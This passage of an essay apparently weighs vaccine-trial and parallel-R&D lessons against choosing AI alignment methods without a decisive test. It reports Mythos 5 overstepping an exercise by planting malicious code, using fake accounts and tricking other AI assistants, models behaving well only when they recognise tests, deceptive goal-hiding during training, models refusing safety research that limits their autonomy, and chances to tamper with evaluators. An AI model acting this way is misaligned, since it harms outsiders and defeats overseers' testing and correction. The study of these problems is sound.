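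The vaccine from CureVac, a German company outside the Warp Speed portfolio, shows how misleading other promising signs could be. It used mRNA to make the same spike protein as the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, but its efficacy in a large trial was only 47%. Scientists were not sure why. The dose was lower, at 12 micrograms against Pfizer's 30 and Moderna's 100, and its chemistry also differed. A manager who had seen the Pfizer and Moderna results but no trial of CureVac's vaccine would very likely have backed it.

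### Antibodies as a stand-in

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as an antibody level, used in place of the outcome patients care about. It can save a lot of time because researchers can measure antibodies within weeks instead of waiting for people to fall ill. In June 2020 the FDA was not ready to approve a COVID-19 vaccine based on a surrogate. It said a surrogate should ideally come from human trials that had counted cases of disease.

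Warp Speed planned for this by arranging a common set of antibody tests across its trials. Researchers took blood from participants after vaccination, then compared the vaccinated people who later caught COVID-19 with those who did not. In their 2022 analysis of the Moderna trial, Peter Gilbert and colleagues measured how far a person's blood serum could be diluted and still block half of the virus's infections in the laboratory. They estimated that the vaccine's efficacy was 78% for people whose serum still worked at a dilution of 10, 91% at 100, and 96% at 1,000. Higher antibody levels clearly went with better protection, though they did not predict perfectly who would fall ill.

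Regulators had begun to use antibodies for narrower comparisons before this work was complete. To extend Pfizer's vaccine to children aged 5 to 11, the FDA relied mainly on evidence that their antibody levels matched those of young adults, whom the large trial had already shown to be protected. A small trial in children provided a check. *Effectiveness of the BNT162b2 vaccine in preventing morbidity and mortality* reports that 3 of 1,514 vaccinated children caught COVID-19, compared with 16 of 747 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 91% with an interval from 68% to 97%. In 2022 the British regulator approved a different vaccine, Valneva's, after a trial compared its antibody levels with those from AstraZeneca's.

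Slaoui had hoped for this in December 2020, because once good vaccines were available it would be unethical in many places to give people a placebo. But the FDA warned that an immune marker established for one kind of vector vaccine might not apply to another, since the two present the spike protein to the immune system differently. Surrogates have also misled doctors in the past. Researchers could trust the antibody measure because large trials had already given them thousands of people whose antibodies and later health they could compare. Anyone who wants a similar shortcut for alignment needs an equivalent of those trials.

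### What the trials left open

The large trials were decisive only on the question researchers had fixed in advance, which was whether the vaccine prevented symptomatic COVID-19 over the first few months in the kinds of people who enrolled. Closely related questions could stay open. In Pfizer's trial, one person in the vaccine group and four in the placebo group had severe cases after the second dose, which gives an efficacy of 75% with an interval from about −153% to 99.5%. In FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), the agency's reviewers saw signs of a benefit against severe disease but could not draw firm conclusions. Moderna's data were much stronger, with all 30 severe cases in the placebo group.

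A trial of this size is too small to reliably detect rare side effects. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one person in 5,000. Doctors discovered the dangerous blood clots linked to the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines, and the heart inflammation linked to the mRNA vaccines, after millions of people had been vaccinated. The clots occurred after a few of every million doses of Janssen's vaccine, and US authorities briefly paused its use in April 2021.

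Nobody knew how long protection would last, either. The FDA asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, mainly because most vaccine reactions begin within six weeks. Regulators first authorised Pfizer's vaccine before there were any data beyond two months, according to *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021). The trials' success then made it harder to measure how long protection lasted. Once a vaccine was available, it was hard to justify withholding it from the placebo group, and vaccinating those people ended the blinded comparison, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*. The FDA had suggested giving each group the other injection without telling anyone the order, which would have kept some of the blinding.

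Pink Sheet noted that the agency also listed as unknown whether the vaccine stopped people from passing on the virus. The main endpoint could not show this because participants who felt well had no reason to come in for a swab. Pfizer's trial report, *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020), left pregnant women, younger children and people with weakened immune systems to later studies.

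The virus also changed. All six vaccines were designed around the spike of the original strain, and the early trials mostly tested them against that strain or close relatives. In separate trials, AstraZeneca's vaccine had an efficacy of about 70% against the Alpha variant but only 10% against Beta, with a confidence interval from below zero to 55%. For most later variants, the vaccines were already in use, and researchers had to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people in health records, without random assignment.

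## How much is a portfolio worth when the test is imperfect or missing?

Much of the economic case for backing several approaches at once comes from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force on developing new weapons in the 1950s. Klein and Meckling (1958), in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions*, argued that a developer should keep many possible products open at the start and narrow the choice as the work goes on. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modeled the idea mathematically. He thought parallel work was best suited to cases where the technical advance was large, nobody knew which alternative was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

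### How a test makes parallel work pay

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells a simple example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. A design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of work, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months.

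With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. A second prototype adds $10 million at the start, but the chance that both designs are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the expected cost falls to $88 million and the time to about 51 months. A third saves another four months but raises the cost to about $91 million. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three is the best number. Each further prototype helps less than the one before. According to Lenfle, RAND's researchers concluded that the benefit drops quickly after three or four.

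All of this benefit depends on the flight test. If the flights revealed nothing, the Air Force would have to pick a prototype blindly. Two prototypes would then cost an expected $100 million and take 58 months, so the second would add $10 million and save no time. According to RAND's summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, parallel work may be a very good strategy if early development can substantially reduce the uncertainty.

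Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force built up to three prototypes in turn, stopped at the first good one, and went ahead with the third regardless of its test results, the expected cost would be only $80.4 million, but the work would take about 66 months. Parallel work therefore mainly saves time. But a manager who works in sequence needs the test just as much, to know when to stop.

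The two strategies also combine well. Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for a case in which each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success would bring benefits of $25,000 a year. The best plan that runs every trial at once has 108 trials and a 66% chance of at least one success. With four rounds, the best plan has up to 264 trials and a 93% chance, because an early success would save the cost of the later rounds. Most of the extra profit comes from having two rounds instead of one. Scherer's calculations explicitly assume that one good solution is enough and that the search can end once someone finds it.

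Most of the later literature makes the same assumption. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes a manager who continues two or more approaches "until a clear choice can be made". The management scholar Christoph Loch and his co-authors call the strategy selectionism. *Management of novel projects under conditions of high uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) illustrates it with a hypothetical military plane that has crashed in the jungle of Laos with a nuclear bomb aboard. The commanders cannot tell which route will succeed, so they send out seven search parties, and any party that finds the bomb will know it has found it.

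Loch's group also studied what happens when trials are less informative. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) simulated projects as searches across a rugged landscape, where a team looks for high ground without seeing the whole map. In some simulations, factors unknown to the team also affected the result. If the team could not run trials in a realistic user environment, it did better by adjusting its work through trial and error than by running several approaches independently and picking the best afterwards.

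They also found that greater complexity could lower the best number of parallel trials when some factors are unknown, although it is normally a reason to run more. De Meyer and colleagues explain that when the parts of a problem interact strongly, an unnoticed factor can undo the decisions a team has made about the factors it does know, so the team learns less from each trial. They suggest that a team may have to learn more first and reach fairly stable ground before it runs approaches in parallel.

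This is a reason to be cautious about launching a very large alignment portfolio early, since researchers still disagree about which factors matter. The 2022 forum post made a similar case for developing shared concepts and a roadmap before a Manhattan Project for alignment. But trial and error also depends on feedback. A team that gets misleading results will adjust its approach in the wrong direction, so working on fewer approaches does not remove the need for a good test.

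### Similar approaches fail together

The value of a portfolio also depends on how different its approaches are. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations Beyond COVID Vaccines?*, show this with 20 vaccine candidates that were in development when Warp Speed made its choices. They take each candidate's chance of success from an earlier model by a group of economists. The four most promising had a 28.8% chance each. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

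1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴ = 74.3%

Three of the four, however, used the same technology, an inactivated (killed) virus, and if that technology did not work against COVID-19, all three would fail. The estimates allow for the possibility that no vaccine may work against the disease, that one technology may not, or that a single candidate may have a fault of its own. Accounting for the shared causes of failure lowers the chance of at least one success to 63.1%. Replacing one of the three similar vaccines with an mRNA candidate raises it to 65.8%, even though the mRNA candidate's own chance was only 21.6%. The weaker candidate adds more because it is less likely to fail at the same time as the others.

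Shared causes of failure also limit the benefit of a very large portfolio. With all 20 candidates, the estimated chance of at least one success is 87.3%, and the last candidate adds only 0.2 percentage points. If all 20 had failed or succeeded independently, the chance would have been about 98%. Alignment methods might also fail together, for example if several of them rely on people judging a model's answers correctly and people cannot do so.

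D'Souza and colleagues add that competing researchers tend to crowd into the most promising areas, so a public funder has reason to reconsider neglected ones. This supports Rosenblatt's case for unconventional alignment research, although they warn that some ideas have too little promise to be worth funding.

Each of these percentages is the chance that the portfolio contains a working vaccine. It is also close to the chance of having one to use, but only because large trials would show which candidates worked. Like Martin and Halina, D'Souza and colleagues think a crash programme is more likely to succeed when it has a concrete goal and the science is fairly settled. Their example is a wartime commission that built on research from the 1930s to develop the first licensed US flu vaccine in less than two years. Crash programmes against anthrax and other less well understood diseases failed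 in the same period.

### When the test makes mistakes

The value of a portfolio depends heavily on the test. Suppose a manager has four alignment approaches, each with an independent 29% chance of working, and can use only one. With a perfect test, the chance of using one that works is 75%, the same as the chance that at least one of the four works. With no test, the manager has to pick blindly, and the chance is 29%. Funding the other three approaches has not raised the chance of success, though the researchers may have learned something from the work.

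Most real tests are somewhere in between. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, call a test imperfect if some uncertainty remains after it, as when engineers test a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel. An imperfect test can reject a design that works or approve one that doesn't (a false pass).

Suppose that 90% of working approaches pass the manager's test, but so do 30% of those that don't work. Out of 1,000 such approaches, 290 would work, and 261 of those would pass the test. Of the 710 that wouldn't work, 213 would also pass. An approach that passes therefore has a 55% chance of working (261 out of 474).

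The table gives the results for four approaches. The manager chooses at random among those that pass and uses none if none passes. The row with two tests assumes that an approach has to pass both, that both tests have the same error rates, and that their errors are independent.

| Test available | Uses an approach that works | Uses an approach that fails | Uses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 71% | 0% |
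| One imperfect test | 51% | 41% | 8% |
| Two imperfect tests | 60% | 16% | 24% |
| Perfect test | 75% | 0% | 25% |

Even a fairly poor test raises the chance of success from 29% to 51% and cuts the chance of using a failing approach from 71% to 41%.

But adding approaches can never lift the manager's chance of success above 55%. With *n* approaches, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.526ⁿ, because each has a 52.6% chance of not passing. The manager then has a 55% chance of having picked one that works:

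chance of using a working approach = (1 − 0.526ⁿ) × 0.55

With ten approaches, the portfolio is 97% likely to contain at least one that works, but the manager still has only a 55% chance of using one that works. Adding approaches makes it more likely that something will pass the test, but it doesn't make a pass more trustworthy. It also raises the chance of using an approach that fails, from 21% with one approach in the portfolio to 41% with four and 45% with ten.

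Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a failing approach would do. If that harm is more than about 1.2 times the benefit of a working approach, the manager does better on average by using nothing, even after a pass. People who expect a misaligned system to be catastrophic would put the harm much higher than that. Those who expect developers to deploy powerful models regardless of test results would compare the 55% with the chance of success if developers chose without a test, and would see a clear improvement.

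The maximum chance of choosing an approach that works is even lower for long shots. If each approach has only a 10% chance of working and the test is equally good, an approach that passes has only a 25% chance of working, because approaches that don't work far outnumber those that do. A portfolio of ten such approaches has a 65% chance of containing at least one that works, but the manager has only a 25% chance of using one. Rosenblatt is right that funding more long shots raises the odds that one succeeds, but the manager also has to identify which one it is.

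D'Souza and colleagues argue that in a crisis governments should worry more about spending too little than too much, since a failed programme is far worse than a wasteful one. The example suggests that the extra money should go to the second test rather than to more approaches, unless the test costs far more than four more approaches. Doubling the portfolio from four approaches to eight raises the chance of success from 51% to 55%, but it also raises the chance of using a failing approach from 41% to 45%. Keeping the original four and paying for the second test raises the chance of success to 60% and lowers the chance of using a failing approach to 16%.

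### What a second test adds

An approach that passes both tests has a 79% chance of working, up from 55% after one. A single test would also give 79% if researchers could cut its false-pass rate from 30% to 10% without rejecting more of the approaches that work.

The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first's, meaning that an ineffective approach that passed the first test is no more likely than any other ineffective approach to pass the second. If both tests wrongly pass the same approaches, an approach that passes both is still only 55% likely to work. If the second test catches one in ten of the first test's false passes and rejects no working approach, the figure is 58%. Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, found that the best testing strategy depends on the correlation between successive tests.

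For the same reason, repeating a test may not help much. In the model that Loch and colleagues use, each result counts as new evidence, so with enough tests a designer can reach any level of confidence short of certainty. This makes sense when errors come from random noise in the measurements, but not when they come from a fixed flaw in the test, because repeating it will produce the same false pass. For example, if an AI model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a hundred more tests that it recognises will add almost no evidence.

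The 55% ceiling depends on several assumptions besides the invented error rates. It assumes that the test gives only a pass or a fail. If the test gave a score, and approaches with higher scores were more likely to work, a manager with many approaches could choose the highest scorer and might do better than 55%. The ceiling also assumes that the error rates stay the same as the portfolio grows. If research teams began adjusting their approaches to pass the test, false passes could become more common, which would lower the ceiling. Finally, it assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Shared causes of failure would lower the ceiling somewhat, because when no approach works, every pass is false.

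### Using several approaches together

The manager would not have to choose if the four approaches could be used together, one working approach was enough, and the failing ones did no harm. The chance of success would then return to 75% without any test. Similarly, investors with a portfolio of many shares do not need to know which will rise, because they collect the gains from whichever do.

The uranium plants of the Manhattan Project had some of this advantage, since a poor plant did not spoil the uranium that another had enriched. With alignment methods, the chance of success depends heavily on how the methods would interact. If they were as closely related as the four most promising vaccines, it would be about 63% instead of 75%. If each method dealt with a different danger and all four had to work, it would be 0.29⁴, or less than 1%. And if training a model to satisfy one method taught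 it to hide what another is meant to detect, using both could be worse than using the second alone.

Even if all the conditions hold, combining the four approaches gives the manager less than a perfect test would. In both cases there is a 25% chance that none of the four works. A manager with a perfect test would learn this in time to hold the system back, while one who combined all four would go ahead without knowing.

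## Why is there no equivalent test for alignment before deployment?

AI companies and government institutes already run many alignment tests on new models before release, and these tests find real faults, but none is decisive. The vaccine trials could be decisive partly because the volunteers resembled the people who would later get the vaccine, a laboratory test could confirm each case, and nobody knew who had received the placebo. A bad vaccine would also have harmed only a limited number of people, and the FDA had published the pass mark in advance. Alignment tests have problems on all five points, some much more serious than others.

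### Testing today's models for tomorrow's

A manager who funds an alignment approach usually wants it to work on models that nobody has built yet, in situations that testers may not have imagined, but the tests have to run on the models available now. The vaccine trials also could not include variants that had not yet appeared, and engineers extrapolate all the time. They can do so safely when they have good reason to expect what they measured to stay the same, as the physicists had with plutonium's rate of spontaneous fission.

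With AI, there are specific reasons to expect change. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes that he thinks current models are mostly well aligned. He worries most about training future models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such training rewards a model for gaining money and influence, and enough of it might produce a model that consistently pursues long-term goals of its own. That model would usually have a reason to act aligned during training, so that its developers leave its goals alone. Training would then stop correcting those goals, because the model's behaviour would already score well.

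In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%. When he wrote the essay, he still considered it the most worrying possibility, but researchers had barely encountered it because developers were not yet doing much training of this kind. His percentages are guesses, but if he is right about the mechanism, an alignment method could pass every test on present models without being tested on the problem it has to solve.

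Even with a single model, a small change in the situation can alter the test result. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gave two small models extra training on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. One of the models can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved just like a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that tested this model with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off to save money, would have relied on a passing result that no longer applied.

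### When nobody can mark the answers

Hubinger also warns that overseers may lose their source of ground truth. If a person can read the record of what a model did and tell whether the model did anything wrong, developers can find a fault, change the training and check again. But if the model is more able than its overseers, its work may be too complex for them to follow and its faults too subtle for them to catch, leaving them with no correct answer to check a test result against.

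Hubinger concedes that this loss of ground truth had not really happened by the time he wrote. Some records were so long that people needed AI help to read them, but nothing in them was fundamentally beyond human understanding. The prospect of this loss is therefore a reason to doubt that today's testing methods will keep working, but it does not explain why there is no decisive test for models that people can still check.

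One critic, in the comments on Hubinger's essay, thinks developers can avoid the problem by using a model they already trust to supervise one that is only slightly more capable, then repeating this with each generation. The critic points to an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, supervised a stronger misaligned model successfully. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope and gives it a reasonable chance, but he questions whether the steps will stay small. If capabilities grow exponentially, even smoothly, the gap between generations keeps widening, and supervision gets harder each time.

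Kaplan suggests a partial way round the same difficulty, which is to have an imperfect judge compare a model before and after a change. The judge's fixed biases affect both ratings equally and cancel out. This fails only if the change lies entirely within the judge's blind spots. The comparison can show that a model has become worse, but someone choosing an alignment method also needs to know whether the model was aligned to begin with.

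### A formal version of the problem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what a tester could conclude from a model's behaviour even with perfect marking. In this framework, an interaction history *h* is a sequence of inputs and the model's responses. A test, *E*, covers only a finite set of histories. A hypothesis, *θ*, specifies how the model would behave in every possible history, including those that no tester tries. It gives the probability of each action *a* as:

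π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*)

Here *z* is any clue the model has about whether it is in a test, such as the wording of its instructions. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on *z*. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, so a model that has learned habits specific to the style of test questions also counts.

A test verifies a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis would produce the same probabilities for everything the tester can observe. The theorem makes three assumptions:

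- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of histories.
- Models can act differently depending on *z*.
- Two different hypotheses exist that agree on everything in the test and disagree somewhere outside it.

Suppose one of these two hypotheses describes an aligned model and the other a model that behaves well only in tests. Given the same inputs and clues, both models produce each response with the same probability. Every possible test record is therefore as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so no analysis of the records can tell the two models apart, however often the tester repeats the test.

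Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In the simulated deployment, they appear only half the time, though the lava is just as deadly. One agent avoids the lava regardless of the guardrails. Another takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

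The theorem is valid, but its third assumption, that two models agree on everything a tester can see, almost immediately implies that the tester cannot tell them apart. The same limit applies to any product that engineers test in a finite number of cases. People accept crash tests because they have good reason to think that cars behave the same way in the laboratory as on the road. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and says that behavioural tests remain informative. The theorem rules out certainty from behaviour alone, but it does not establish how likely normal training is to produce a model that behaves well only in tests. A decisive test needs to persuade informed people, which does not require certainty.

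Santos-Grueiro easily trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described deployment. The model chose correctly on every new prompt. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds of them. A tester who varied the wording would have noticed a problem. The experiment shows that models can switch their behaviour in this way, but not how often they do so when nobody trains them to.

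The same paper includes a formula that is more useful for designing tests. Let *V* be the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any behaviour, and let *I* be the amount of information the model receives about which of the two it is in. Then:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

If a model could tell tests from real use with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, *I* would be about 0.02 and *V* could be at most about 0.2. A model that never sabotaged its work in tests might still do so in up to 20% of real cases. To lower this limit to one in a thousand, tests would have to be so realistic that the model's accuracy was no higher than 50.05%. More realistic tests reduce how much the model's behavior can differ between tests and real use, but they would have to be almost perfect to rule out a rare and very harmful act.

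None of this applies to evidence from inside the model. Hubinger sees interpretability as a way to keep some ground truth, because a more capable model may get better at appearing aligned without getting better at hiding its internal reasoning. Santos-Grueiro is more cautious because researchers have not established which internal features correspond to robust alignment.

### How often models recognise a test

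Whether the problem matters in practice depends on how well models can spot a test and whether they act on it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., April 2026) examined both alignment and awareness of being tested. It placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each had chances to sabotage safety research, for instance by doing a task badly on purpose. Another AI model played the user and supplied the results of the commands run by the model being tested.

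Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some samples as attempts, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for an early version of Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%.

Souly and colleagues also checked how realistic the simulation was by running ordinary coding tasks through it and asking models to tell the simulated version from a record of real use. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But all the models found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. They point out that this may be because of the task and not the simulation. A model might reasonably be suspicious if asked to help retrain itself, but it would then be equally suspicious of the same request in real life,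 so the test would still be a fair guide. The bigger gap in the evidence is that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of getting away with it.

Counting how often a model mentions a test may also understate its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated prompts mentioning a real user from prompts mentioning an evaluator, then used that direction to distinguish ordinary conversations from benchmark questions. Given one of each at random, the direction correctly identified the benchmark question more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers expressed no awareness of being tested.

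For individual prompts, the internal signal correlated only weakly with the model's statements about tests (below 0.19). Pushing a model's activity along the same direction did make it talk more about tests, so the two are related. This is decent evidence that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. But the signal may partly reflect differences in topic and style between benchmark questions and everyday chat, and so few answers mention a test that the correlation is based on little data.

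At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model, according to Heidari and colleagues, who cite a 2026 Anthropic document. The model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. Declining was better than issuing a false pass, but a manager waiting for the result would have learned nothing about whether the model was aligned.

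Other evidence suggests that recognising a test often makes little difference to how a model behaves. Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues (2026), who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In Kaplan's experiments, the questions that looked most like tests revealed just as much harmful drift as the others. A high rate of test awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but it does not show that the result is wrong.

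### The July 2026 incident

This doubt later mattered a great deal in one of AISI's own tests. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project. It created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting the code and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping.

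AISI's incident report, quoted by Willison (2026), records 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises between 25 and 28 July, with no known harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs.

For the follow-up, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, so it would have passed a test that asked it about right and wrong. But it attacked every time they let it carry on with the task. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three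 of 25 runs.

They also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
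| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5 in alignment testing, but they may be either better aligned or better at noticing when they are being tested. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, and the share was much higher for the later models. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing about the cause, although AISI's report leaves the question open. Looking only at the runs in which the later models did not mention a test would not settle it either, if models can recognize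 a test without saying so.

The two zeros in the table also have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles, so it might attack if the job were easier. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fake, and a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse than it would in real use. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

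A manager comparing the training behind Mythos 5 with the training behind Opus 5.5 would see a drop from 60% to zero and still not know which method to fund. Vaccine researchers avoided this kind of confusion by blinding the participants, but nobody has a reliable way to blind a model that can work out whether it is being tested.

Testers know about most of this awareness only because they can read the models' written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS, developers also used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that evaluated them, which would give a misaligned model an opportunity to tamper with its own test.

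### A full trial could be the disaster

The Trinity test was a full trial of a dangerous device, but its builders chose when and where to set it off, and a failure would mainly have wasted plutonium and time. If the fear is that an AI system would seize power given a real chance, a full trial has to give it that chance. Passing would be very good evidence, but if the system failed, there might be nobody able to use the result.

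This objection applies only to the most extreme harms. For lesser ones, testers can run fairly realistic trials and accept some risk. They can also simulate an opportunity to cause harm, but the model may recognise the simulation. AISI faced a small version of this trade-off in July, when live internet access made its exercises more realistic but also let the models reach real people. Anthropic notes that such access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. The follow-up experiments were safely simulated, and most of the models considered in their reasoning whether the services were real.

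The critic who commented on Hubinger's essay doubts that any single failure would be final. New models are expensive and improve gradually, so none is likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and developers can learn from mistakes as bridge builders do. Hubinger agrees that one new model is unlikely to take over the world directly. He worries more that a misaligned model will help design its successor and align it to itself instead of to people. Bridge builders can see when a bridge has fallen, but developers might not notice this kind of sabotage until much later. The critic's argument therefore depends on early failures being noticeable as well as survivable.

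### Disagreement about success

People also disagree about what a test should measure. Hubinger wrote that choosing between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would reach after ideal reflection would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude's. One commenter replied that the model had covered at most a millionth of the distance to that standard. Much of the exchange that followed was about what ideal reflection would mean for an AI model.

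More ordinary cases can be ambiguous too. In AISI's case study, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, particularly when the research would reduce a model's autonomy. People could disagree about whether this is a failure to do what users intend or caution that a developer might want.

This is probably the easiest of the problems to manage. Experts also disagreed about the FDA's 50% threshold, but the agency set it anyway. A funder could also choose a narrow standard, since people agree much more readily about serious failures than about complete success. For example, AISI and Anthropic both treated the July attacks as beyond what the exercise allowed.

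### How much can present models teach?

Some alignment researchers think pessimists underrate the feedback already available. Most approaches depend on something that people can check on models that are not yet dangerous. If a method requires researchers to understand a model's internal workings, they can check whether they understand those of current models. If it requires tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use, they can measure how well models tell the two apart, as AISI did.

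Researchers can also produce some of the feared behaviour, such as a model gaming its reward, and see whether a remedy works. Models with deliberately planted faults are called model organisms. On this view, a sensible manager favours methods that have no particular reason to break down just when failure becomes catastrophic.

Pessimists reply that all of this evidence comes from a substitute for the real problem. Every technical plan has to apply knowledge from a world without superhuman AI to a world with it. This includes theoretical plans, because their assumptions also come from experience. Better research can reduce the uncertainty but never remove it, and without results from superhuman systems, researchers cannot be sure that they are making progress. Not everyone who makes this argument thinks the task is hopeless. Some want developers to take smaller steps, so that they learn more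 before each one.

The optimists are right that a manager would have some evidence to guide the choice. If an approach depends on tests that models cannot recognise, and models learn to recognise them, the manager has a solid reason to cut it. Successes are harder to interpret, as the pessimists point out, because an approach that works on every present model may still fail on a later one, though their argument doesn't show that it will. How strongly a success supports relying on the approach for later models depends on how much those models differ from the ones already tested, and there is no agreed way to measure that in advance.

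## How well do today's tests pick out alignment methods that work?

Without a decisive test, a manager has to rely on proxies, which are things people can measure now in place of the outcome that matters. One way to judge a proxy is to check whether the method that scores best on it also scores best on data, models or tests that played no part in choosing it. Two Anthropic-backed experiments in 2026 allow this check, because the researchers had AI agents invent, train and score large numbers of alignment methods.

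### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment dealt with weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker AI model labels the training data for a stronger one. On a small scale, the weak model stands in for people who would have to supervise a system more able than themselves. But the experimenters know the correct labels, so they can check how much the strong model has learned.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, mainly used the task of judging which of two chat replies is better. The teacher was a model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. They scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

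PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. If the teacher got 60% of answers right and the ceiling was 80%, a student that got 75% right would have a PGR of 0.75.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for roughly $18,000. The agents chose their own experiments and shared results on a forum. Each had a different, deliberately vague starting direction. In a run without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though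 they still reached almost three times the human score.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' chat methods on mathematics and coding. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

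The method that did better on chat also did better on both new tasks. This gives the ranking some support, but the evidence comes from only two methods, and the runner-up would have been a bad choice for code.

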